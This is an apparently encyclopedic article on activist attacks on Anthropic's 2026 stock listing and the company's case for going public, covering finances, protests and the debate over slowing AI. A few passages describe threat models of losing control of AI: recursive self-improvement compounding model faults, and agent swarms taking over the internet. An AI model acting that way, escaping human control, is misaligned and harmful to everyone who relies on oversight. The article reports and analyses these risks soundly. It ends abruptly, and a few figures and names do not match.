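# The Guardrails Alliance's attack on Anthropic's stock market listing

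## Anthropic's listing and the October 2026 attack on it

In October 2026 two American campaign groups, the Guardrails Alliance and Stop Funding Billionaires, attacked the planned stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. They accused its founders of gambling with humanity's future to enrich themselves. Anthropic went ahead with the listing, selling 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November. Common Dreams' *Stop the Tech Oligarchs* (2026) reported protests and arrests that day.

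Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its seven co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Anthropic has presented itself from the start as the careful one among the leading AI developers, and the October accusation directly challenges that claim.

### What the two groups said

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched in June 2026 to support AI regulation, with money from tech workers, labour unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its funds at the time at about $5 million. The exact wording and day of its October statement on Anthropic are uncertain, so the line about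 gambling with humanity's future is a summary of the charge, not a quotation.

Stop Funding Billionaires, a campaign to keep retirement savings and public funds away from the very rich, put more in writing. Its main text on the listing is a petition, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, which it sponsored with the Action Center on Race and the Economy, Climate Defenders, Americans for Financial Reform and the American Association of University Professors. The petition addresses the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, other bankers working on the share sale, large asset managers, and the state and local officials who look after public employees' pensions. It asks them to boycott Anthropic's share sale, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and pledge that no taxpayer or retirement money will go to bailing out AI companies. This is a much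 bigger demand than stopping one listing, because a pension fund that agreed to it would stop putting new money into the whole industry.

The petition responds to Anthropic's plan to list and to an essay that Amodei published in September, in which he argued that the industry should slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The sponsors contrasted the essay with the share sale and wrote of executives "who profess concern while accelerating the very same risks". Much of the best evidence for and against this accusation appeared after the petition, which went online before Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The sponsors therefore did not have the prospectus's ownership figures, voting arrangements or warnings to investors when they wrote it.

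Some of the strongest language around the listing comes from people outside the Guardrails Alliance or is aimed at targets other than Anthropic. "Billionaire power grab" is a slogan on the home page of Stop Funding Billionaires about how retirement money is used in general. The page names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and several others, but does not mention Anthropic. It also accuses money managers, not AI developers, of gambling with people's futures. In a September post, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused the company itself of gambling. According to Fortune (2026), two current employees replied in agreement, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who shared Coxon's concerns, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development.

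*STOP THE TECH OLIGARCHS*, Planet Over Profit's call to the listing-day protest, makes the charge of greed most bluntly, describing Anthropic as trying to "get rich quick before the bubble bursts". It also says Anthropic is looking to raise trillions of dollars, a figure that is too high by a factor of ten or more because it confuses the company's value with the money it raised.

Anthropic and its accusers both describe the company's development of AI as a bet. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the passage, Anthropic says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". It argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers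 at the frontier than to leave it to others. The two sides disagree about the odds and about whether the founders are motivated by safety or money.

### From the confidential filing to the first day of trading

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Before it, the shares belong to founders, employees and private investors, who have few chances to sell. In the offering, the company and its banks fix a price and sell a block of shares to investors who have placed orders. The shares then start trading on an exchange, where buyers and sellers set the price. The company receives cash from the shares it sells in the offering, but not from later trading between investors. Existing shareholders receive cash from the offering only if they sell some of their own shares in it, but they get a public price for their shares and, usually after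 a waiting period of some months, an easy way to sell them.

A US company that wants to list its shares must first file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The S-1 sets out the company's finances, ownership and risks. The SEC checks whether the disclosure is adequate. It does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the product is good for humanity, so opponents of a listing are limited in what they can ask of it. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) called on the SEC to step in, citing murky finances, unaudited results for 2026 and large spending commitments. Complaints of that kind fall within the SEC's remit, but a complaint about existential risk would have to go to Congress.

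The rules let a company submit its S-1 confidentially at first, provided that it publishes the document at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft. It had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). In its brief notice, Anthropic (2026) said that the filing gave it "the option to go public", subject to the SEC's review and market conditions, and that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price.

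The word "option" has some bearing on the accusation, because when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, nothing obliged Anthropic to list in the autumn, or at all. A critic can fairly say that the company chose to carry on. A defender can answer that Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown among developers and governments, and that he did not ask in his essay for any one company to go without funding while its rivals raised money.

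Anthropic published the S-1 on Monday 26 October. Ortutay and Condon (2026) reviewed the 335-page filing for the Associated Press in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* and found fast-growing revenue, a heavy loss and a long list of risks. Most of the risks were ordinary, such as losing key staff, running into regulation and failing to secure enough computing power, but Anthropic also told investors that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and that companies also write such passages to protect themselves against later lawsuits. The warning is therefore not a confession, but most prospectuses contain nothing like it, and it matches what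 Amodei says when the law doesn't require him to.

The public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic placed a further $26 billion of stock privately, for a total of about $107 billion. The public offering fell about $5 billion short of the $86 billion record that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had set in June, but the total including the private placement exceeded it.

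On 19 November the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offering price. Investors who received shares in the offering had gained $14.17 a share by the close, or about $13.9 billion in total. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13%.

### Why reports of the company's value differ

Reports around the time of the listing put Anthropic's value between $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the total number of its shares, including the great majority that it did not sell in the offering. Reports differed on both the share price and the number of shares.

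Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion a few hours before trading began. At the offering price of $83, that implies roughly 18.1 billion shares. The lowest reported valuation, $1.4 trillion, implies about 16.9 billion. A gap of 1.2 billion shares can easily arise, depending on whether an analyst counts the shares that employees have a right to receive later and the 980 million new ones. Both share counts are approximate because the reported valuations are round numbers. Multiplying them by the day's three prices gives the following results.

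| Price used | Value with 16.9 billion shares | Value with 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering) | $1.40 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.64 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $111.50 (opening trade) | $1.88 trillion | $2.02 trillion |

Common Dreams ran its $2 trillion headline on listing day, about an hour before the market closed. That figure matches the one in the bottom right-hand corner, but the headline may equally have repeated a forecast, since $2 trillion was already the top of the range that Ortutay and Condon gave in October. For most purposes the closing price is the one to use, and it values Anthropic at between $1.6 and $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day.

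Anthropic sold between 5% and 6% of itself in the public offering, whichever share count is used. Almost all of the accusers' objections, including those to the founders' wealth and their power over the company, concern shares outside the offering.

### What can be tested

The accusation bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately.

One accusation is about personal gain. The seven founders together own nearly 500 million shares, so the listing gave them a large fortune on paper, and they have promised to give most of it away. The size of the fortune and the firmness of the promise can be checked, but "to enrich themselves" is a claim about motive, which can't be settled from their shareholdings. The evidence can show whether the founders arranged things as people mainly after money would.

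Control of the company is clearer, because the S-1 describes it. According to Stokel-Walker's summary in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust has the right to appoint a majority of the directors. He asks who gets to say no when commercial interest conflicts with the company's stated mission.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Tangermann wrote that a listed Anthropic would be beholden "first and foremost" to its shareholders. That overstates the directors' legal duty to shareholders, but he has a point about who can hold directors to their duty. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the public purpose against shareholders'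 interests, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic concedes much of the claim that what it builds is dangerous. In his September essay, Amodei warned that, without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of releasing a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. But the October accusation also requires that Anthropic's work, and the money from the listing in particular, make the danger greater than it would otherwise be, which Anthropic denies in its "calculated bet".

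The charge of political influence concerns the rules that will apply to Anthropic. Lansing contrasts the company's public opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its endorsement of SB 53, a weaker law that took effect in 2026, and looks at the company's spending in the 2026 midterm elections. The test is whether this spending and lobbying promoted stricter rules for Anthropic itself or rules that it found convenient.

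The last part of the case, the public's exposure to loss, has the most support outside the AI safety world. Two days after the S-1 appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that Anthropic could leave Americans "holding the bag", as Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported. Scherer used the same image for workers, small investors and retirees, and cited footnotes in Anthropic's accounts that list nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of them running into the 2030s. Planet Over Profit went further, claiming that the listing would force retirement funds to invest. At most, this is true of funds that track a share index, which have to buy a stock once the index includes it. The number of savers affected and the amount of their money invested depend on each index's rules.

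## The case made by the Guardrails Alliance and Stop Funding Billionaires

Of the two groups behind the October attack, the Guardrails Alliance spends money to elect legislators who will regulate AI, while Stop Funding Billionaires campaigns over retirement savings. Stop Funding Billionaires targeted Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and a few financiers before it took up AI listings. The two groups appear to have no formal tie. The Guardrails Alliance did not sponsor the petition against the listing, and *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) does not list the Alliance among the groups at the Nasdaq protest.

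### A small election fund and a large one

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic political operatives, launched the Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026. They had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections. Their opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It had more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Thomas said she was not trying to match that sum. According to The Next Web, she wanted to offer a "political home" to people who fear that the anti-regulation part of the industry is trying to buy elections.

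The group's first race was a congressional primary in New York the following week. It put $250,000 behind Alex Bores, a former engineer and state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers disclose their safety protocols. Leading the Future had already spent more than $7 million to defeat him. The Next Web reported that Bores's advertisement featured Adam Raine's parents, who say their teenage son took his own life after talking with ChatGPT for months.

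In October the Guardrails Alliance bought its first advertisements for the general election. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that it would spend $1.2 million on digital, YouTube and streaming television advertisements against three candidates whom Leading the Future supported. They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whose opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist. The purchase was less than 1% of the more than $140 million that Leading the Future had raised by then. The reports on Bores and on the October advertisements were both published before the votes, so they do not show whether the group's spending worked.

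The Guardrails Alliance may have done more damage to Leading the Future by organising than by advertising. Shortly before the October purchase, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. That is five times what the Guardrails Alliance had at its launch. Curi gave the group a good deal of credit for rallying tech workers, but did not say that it caused this withdrawal.

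### A campaign about other people's pensions

It is harder to tell who runs Stop Funding Billionaires, because its home page names no leaders. Its website probably dates from November 2025, when its logo was uploaded. The best clue to who runs it is *A Strategy to Stop the Flow of Our Money to Billionaires*, an article by Myklebust and Bhatti, two staff members of the Action Center on Race and the Economy, which is one of the petition's sponsors. The article proposed three steps for trade unions: tell members how their retirement money is invested, mobilise them to keep it away from billionaires, and invest it in things that benefit their own communities. Stop Funding Billionaires lists the same three steps, the first in almost the same words. The Action Center therefore probably supplied the campaign's strategy, and it may well run the campaign.

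The strategy grew out of thinking about pensions that has little to do with AI. A pension is pay that workers agreed to receive later. Until then, trustees hand the money to asset managers, who charge fees and invest it, sometimes in companies that make life worse for those workers. Myklebust and Bhatti gave an example from California, where public pension funds had invested in funds run by the private equity firm Blackstone, which bought housing in San Diego and raised the rents. Some of the public workers whose pensions had helped pay for the housing then faced the higher rents. Traditional state and local pension funds held $6.1 trillion when Myklebust and Bhatti wrote, and the two argued that workers could redirect some of it by acting together.

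Their examples of success are mostly resolutions and demands. Teachers in Portland, Oregon, called on the state to withdraw pension money from the owner of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. A union of Californian public employees voted for divestment from makers of AI for military use, among many other things. The painters' union is the only case in which a union leader announced that a pension fund was selling.

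A stock market listing suits this kind of campaign better than most investments do. It has a date, a known group of banks, and a limited number of large buyers the public can identify. *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, Stop Funding Billionaires' petition against Anthropic's share sale, is addressed to some of these people by name. One is Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, who, as sole trustee of the state's pension fund, can decide such a matter without a board.

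But an official like DiNapoli has to invest in the financial interest of the fund's members. He would have some trouble defending a decision to turn down Anthropic's shares because AI might end humanity, but very little if his reason was that they were overpriced. This gives a pension campaign a practical reason to talk about a bubble, even if its supporters are more worried about something else.

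### The argument at its strongest

The argument below combines the October accusation and the petition with points from other opponents of the listing, because neither group has set it all out in one place.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. | Fact |
| They build it anyway. | Fact |
| The listing makes them very rich. | Fact |
| The listing gives Anthropic money to develop AI faster. | Fact about the money, prediction about the speed |
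| The new wealth will help its owners to shape the rules for AI. | Prediction |
| The people who would suffer in a catastrophe had no vote. | Fact |
| Nobody may put others in such danger without their consent. | Judgement about legitimacy |
| The founders are doing it for the money. | Claim about motive |

Nobody seriously disputes what the founders say and do. Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports the October filing alongside Amodei's warning that advanced AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) points out that in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed for listings. The clash between Amodei's September essay and the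 share sale is harder to put down to bad timing when the same thing had happened three months earlier.

Amodei is one of the accusers' best witnesses to the danger, so they are asking people to believe him about the risk but doubt his reasons for taking it. Both views can be right, since people are often honest about a risk and less honest, even with themselves, about why they take it. But the accusers can't also dismiss his warnings as marketing, because marketing would be no evidence that Anthropic is gambling with humanity's future.

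The claim about speed is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic can spend much of the $107 billion it raised in November on computing power. But it had also raised $65 billion a few months earlier without a listing, so the right comparison is with an Anthropic that had gone back to private investors and raised what it could. The listing probably did speed the company up, but by much less than if Anthropic could have raised none of the $107 billion privately. Whether a faster Anthropic makes the world more or less dangerous is a separate question, given that its competitors are also advancing.

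The prediction about political power connects the listing to the Guardrails Alliance's work on elections. On listing day, Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) quoted a campaigner who expected AI money to have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". The founders' shares are certainly worth enough to make this possible. At the first day's closing price they were worth about $48 billion on paper, and 1% of that is more than three times what Leading the Future has raised. It is much less certain which side the money would support. In the Bores race, money from Anthropic helped a candidate who wanted more regulation. A critic therefore has to argue either that this will change or that a company shouldn't have such influence even when it asks for stricter rules. The second argument seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the founders will do.

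The moral case rests mostly on consent. Direct Message News pointed out that Anthropic had to warn the people who bought its shares, but nobody asked everyone else whether they accepted the risk. An investor who thinks the risk is too high can decline to buy, but will still be exposed to any harm the company's models cause. Even the buyers got little say, because the founders keep a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

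Companies impose risks on strangers all the time without a public vote. Airlines fly over houses and chemical plants operate near towns, and societies manage the risks mainly through regulation beforehand and compensation afterwards. The accusers can reasonably answer this objection by saying that both are weak for advanced AI. Compensation is useless after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts and the company along with the victims. A nuclear power station needs a licence before it operates, but no American regulator has to approve an advanced AI model before its release. The RAISE Act requires developers to disclose how they handle risks, which is useful to the public, but it doesn't require them to get the public's permission.

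If this reasoning is right, it would apply even if Anthropic had stayed private or its founders had given away every share. It would also apply to OpenAI, Google and any other developer working at the same level. The listing makes the problem larger by adding money and perhaps political influence, but the lack of consent predates it. Someone who accepts the argument should want a law that covers all developers, which stopping one company's share sale would bring about only indirectly. The petition's sponsors moved towards this broader approach when they asked for a pause in all AI investment.

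The claim that the founders act for the money is the easiest part of the argument to turn into a slogan, but the least important. People who sincerely believed they were saving the world could still be wrong to risk other people's lives without their consent. If anything, insisting on greed weakens the accusers' case, because Anthropic can reply with evidence about the founders' character and their promises to charity, and leave the question of consent unanswered.

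### How Anthropic became a target

In June, Anthropic and the Guardrails Alliance were on the same side. The Alliance and Public First Action, which had received $20 million from Anthropic, both backed Bores against Leading the Future. For this reason, The Next Web did not describe the race as a simple contest between big money and ordinary people.

The Guardrails Alliance originally complained that AI investors were paying for weak rules. That complaint doesn't fit Anthropic very well, since the company has called for binding ones. The October accusation is that Anthropic builds and profits from a technology while warning about its danger, and asking for regulation is no defence against that. The two complaints are consistent, but a group that had been fighting the opponents of regulation was now attacking a company whose money had helped its own candidate.

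The group may have changed its position because of its supporters. The Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers, and in September some of the loudest criticism of Anthropic came from people who worked there or had just left. A group that wants to be a political home for such people could hardly stay silent about their employer. This is a guess, and the change seems to have been limited. The group criticized Anthropic but kept spending its money against its original enemy, Leading the Future, which supported all three candidates the group opposed in its October advertising campaign. Curi did not mention Anthropic's listing.

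Opposing the listing was a smaller step for Stop Funding Billionaires, which already objected to pension money going to technology companies and publicises a figure of $4.4 billion for US pension funds' direct investments in Palantir. Pension funds might also invest in Anthropic. The group had the petition online by 14 October. #TeslaTakedown, a campaign against Musk's car company, later joined the sponsors, so opponents of one of Anthropic's competitors were now also opposing Anthropic. In its call to the Nasdaq protest, the activist group Planet Over Profit even named Musk among the billionaires it said would make billions from Anthropic's listing.

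Others joined in during November. On the 2nd, the writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer urged policymakers to halt the listings of large technology companies. Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message* (2026) reported their warning that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could put workers' retirement savings at risk. On the 18th, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacks Anthropic's reputation for safety (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Its concern was losing control of AI, whereas Klein and Glazer were worried about savers.

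### The protest at Nasdaq

On 19 November, while Amodei and other executives rang the opening bell inside, demonstrators stood outside in Times Square with signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI" and shared a small pink megaphone. Besides Stop Funding Billionaires and Planet Over Profit, Hendrix listed Climate Defiance, Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change, and the New York branches of the Sunrise Movement, ACT UP, the Democratic Socialists of America and Jewish Voice for Peace. Most of these groups exist for other causes, such as the climate, housing, HIV or Palestinian rights.

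James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said that Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He expected an AI bubble to burst within five or ten years and called it worse than the property bubble of 2008. Brandon Cuicchi of ACT UP talked about hospitals replacing staff with AI. Kenny Moll, of the Sunrise Movement and a campaign called QuitGPT, was worried about the environment and about AI companies' work with governments on surveillance. Aber Kawas, who had just won a seat in the New York State Senate, accused AI companies of drawing public money away from communities.

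Of the five people Hendrix quoted by name, only Bryce Rogers spoke mainly about the risks of the technology itself. Rogers, who belongs to a group called Resisting Automated Disempowerment, objected that the listing was going ahead while the public knew too little about those risks. He said that a recent report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had left him with more questions than answers. He also praised the RAISE Act and wanted more regulation like it, views that would have fitted well with those of the Guardrails Alliance in June.

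Police made arrests and led away a demonstrator in a Greenpeace T-shirt who had sat down with a sign at the entrance to Nasdaq. The organisers later released a statement from one of the people arrested, which made two demands: "freeze reckless AI development and don't bail out Big Tech" when the bubble bursts.

In October, the petition's sponsors had also asked for a promise of no bailouts, but their other demands were a boycott of the share sale and a pause in investment. By the morning of the protest, the banks had already set the price, so it was too late to boycott the sale. A freeze on development also differs from a pause in investment because it would need a law or an agreement among the developers, whereas banks and pension funds can stop investing on their own.

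The two demands conflict more than the organisers seem to have noticed. Investors were paying for Anthropic's expected growth, so a government freeze on AI development would probably cause the crash that Inniss feared, and pension funds that had bought the shares would lose money. In October that risk was a good reason to keep pension funds from buying, but once they had bought, it gave their members a reason to hope that no freeze would come. Someone can still support both demands on the grounds that a crash now would be smaller than a crash later, but none of the speakers Hendrix quoted made that argument.

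A second protest on the same day used language closer to that of October. About a hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices to denounce its race towards ever more powerful models, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026).

The October campaign and the protests had no demonstrable effect on the listing. Anthropic sold all the shares it offered, and the first trade was 34% above the $83 offering price, so investors wanted more shares at that price than they could get. With demand that high, a boycott by some pension funds leaves more shares for other investors. It would have hurt Anthropic only if so many investors had refused to buy that the banks had to lower the price or sell fewer shares. Hendrix mentioned no bank or fund that had agreed to take part. The figures don't rule out a smaller effect, such as a pension fund quietly ordering fewer shares than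 it otherwise would have.

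## Anthropic's case for going public

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever replied directly to the Guardrails Alliance or Stop Funding Billionaires. Dario Amodei came closest to answering the gambling charge on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote about people who imagine that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this view was wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

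This answers only part of the accusation. Anthropic is still betting even if it can improve the odds, and Claude's Constitution calls the company's strategy a bet. But if Amodei is right that the odds can change, a listing that helps Anthropic improve them could be good for everyone, and the company's case for going public depends on this possibility.

### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. In a January essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thought AI was such a valuable prize that people would find it very hard to restrain.

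If so, Anthropic argues, it is better to have careful developers among the leaders, because they can study the dangers of the most capable models directly and show competitors that safety and commercial success are compatible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called this a "race to the top" and presented it as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to authoritarian governments.

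Staying among the leading AI companies takes enormous computing power, which costs more than private investors can supply for long. A stock market listing gives Anthropic access to much more money. On its listing website, Anthropic also told investors that well-managed AI could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach.

Anthropic's need for capital doesn't show whether having a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer, so that question has to be answered first. If such a company makes the world safer, giving it more money is probably good. If it makes the world more dangerous, raising more money makes the result worse.

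### How much money Anthropic needs

In June, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company was going public because of the cost of training advanced models and running them for customers. According to *The Case for Public Capital*, a summary of her remarks, she considered public markets the best source of investment on that scale. She also said that Anthropic had chosen not to build its own data centres, and would rather have slightly too little computing power than pay for capacity it might not use.

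Computing can be very expensive even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. But $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

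Even so, Anthropic was not about to run out of money. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its net loss of about $80 billion for the same period came mostly from accounting, because as Anthropic's value rose, it had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares.

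Anthropic's long-term commitments are a better reason for raising money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and an amended filing a few days later gave $895.4 billion. The cash on hand in October would cover about 15% of the amended figure, and the $107 billion raised in November another 12%. Anthropic itself may have received somewhat less than $107 billion, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell in the offering too.

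At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover its $895.4 billion in commitments, even if it had no other costs. Most of the commitments run into the 2030s, so it has time, but it must either keep growing quickly or raise more money. A listing helps it raise money because a public company can sell new shares to a much larger group of investors.

This makes Daniela Amodei's explanation plausible for the next decade, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to list in 2026, when private investors were still supplying tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic also took on the commitments itself, so a critic can say that it created its own need for capital. Anthropic can reply that it couldn't have stayed at the frontier without them, which brings the argument back to whether it should be at the frontier.

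Anthropic had other reasons to list. The Associated Press suggested that a need for cash might explain why it was moving a year ahead of OpenAI, but also pointed out that demand for AI shares could collapse and that several technology companies had recently withdrawn their listings. So Anthropic may have wanted to sell while investors were still keen. Its employees and early backers also stood to gain from being able to sell their shares, as Fortune (2026) noted in June.

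### Anthropic's calls for a slowdown

On 4 June, three days after announcing its confidential filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. They also reported that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

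Favaro and Clark worried that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human help, and those successors do the same. Small faults in today's models could then grow from one generation to the next until people lost control. The two wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement might never happen, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

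They proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Checking this is harder than checking for missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to take part, provided that other leading developers verifiably did so too.

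They wrote that Anthropic could stop on its own immediately, but that doing so would mostly change which company was in front.

The post came so soon after the filing that commentators discussed the two together. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the older charge that Anthropic does "doom marketing", advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasted the filing, which assumes continued progress, with the post, which is about being able to stop it, but rejected the charge of hypocrisy.

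The timing is weak evidence of bad faith. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but investors also learn from it that governments may one day restrict the product and that the company would welcome this. If Anthropic had only wanted to raise its share price, it could have left out the part about restrictions.

In July, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief listed the objections that quickly followed, including that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

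Amodei's September essay was more urgent than the June post because he wanted the industry to slow down now, not just have the option to. He thought progress would still seem fast even with a slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that he also called for independent safety auditors and global cooperation on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed that a slower pace was needed.

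In November, Amodei turned to legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviewed Amodei's proposed principles, which include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposed stopping altogether.

### Slowing down while raising record sums

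Anthropic reconciles its calls for a slowdown with its fundraising by making most of the slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry taking part. It told investors in the S-1 that it had advocated industry-wide standards to keep AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety work. Lansing quoted passages warning that such rules would also apply to Anthropic and could slow its growth. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

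This position is consistent. A country can fund its army while negotiating a disarmament treaty, and few people would call that hypocrisy if it negotiates seriously. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its existing customers, and would still need it if every developer stopped improving its models. By warning investors, the company has made it harder for them to complain later that they didn't expect a slowdown.

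In the meantime, Anthropic's capacity to automate AI research, the process it wants to limit, still grows. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the S-1 is to automate AI research, and Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on the speed of that automation. The plan and the proposal are compatible only if the limit also binds those rivals. Without a law or an agreement, Anthropic will follow the business plan, which the listing helps to fund.

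Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic played down in the S-1 both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors got a milder version of the argument than readers of Amodei's essays did.

### Whether a careful company slows the race

The best evidence that Anthropic improves its competitors is its safety policy. In September 2023, it published commitments to test its models for dangerous abilities and tighten security as those abilities grew. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had been first and the others had followed within months.

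The dates support him, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably sped up the change and supplied a model for it, though some version of it would likely have happened anyway.

Competitors copy Anthropic's products as well as its safety policies. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which lets its models write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI and Google released competing coding tools within months. Anthropic's revenue also gives rivals a reason to spend more and shows their investors that the spending can pay off. If Anthropic gets credit for the safety policies that others adopted after it, it should also take some of the blame for speeding up the race among AI companies.

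Jacob Coxon accused both OpenAI, where he had previously worked, and Anthropic of gambling, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). He evidently didn't think Anthropic's greater concern for safety made it an exception. By late November, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, was describing a split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it.

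Anthropic replies that restraint by one company doesn't work, and it can point to its own history. Its founders held back an early version of Claude because they feared starting a race, but OpenAI, their former employer, started it anyway with ChatGPT, as Singh (2026) recounted in *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First*. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first and delayed the race by a few months at most.

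Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Anthropic says it would slow down if others verifiably did, which implies a different order of preferences. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one developer, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

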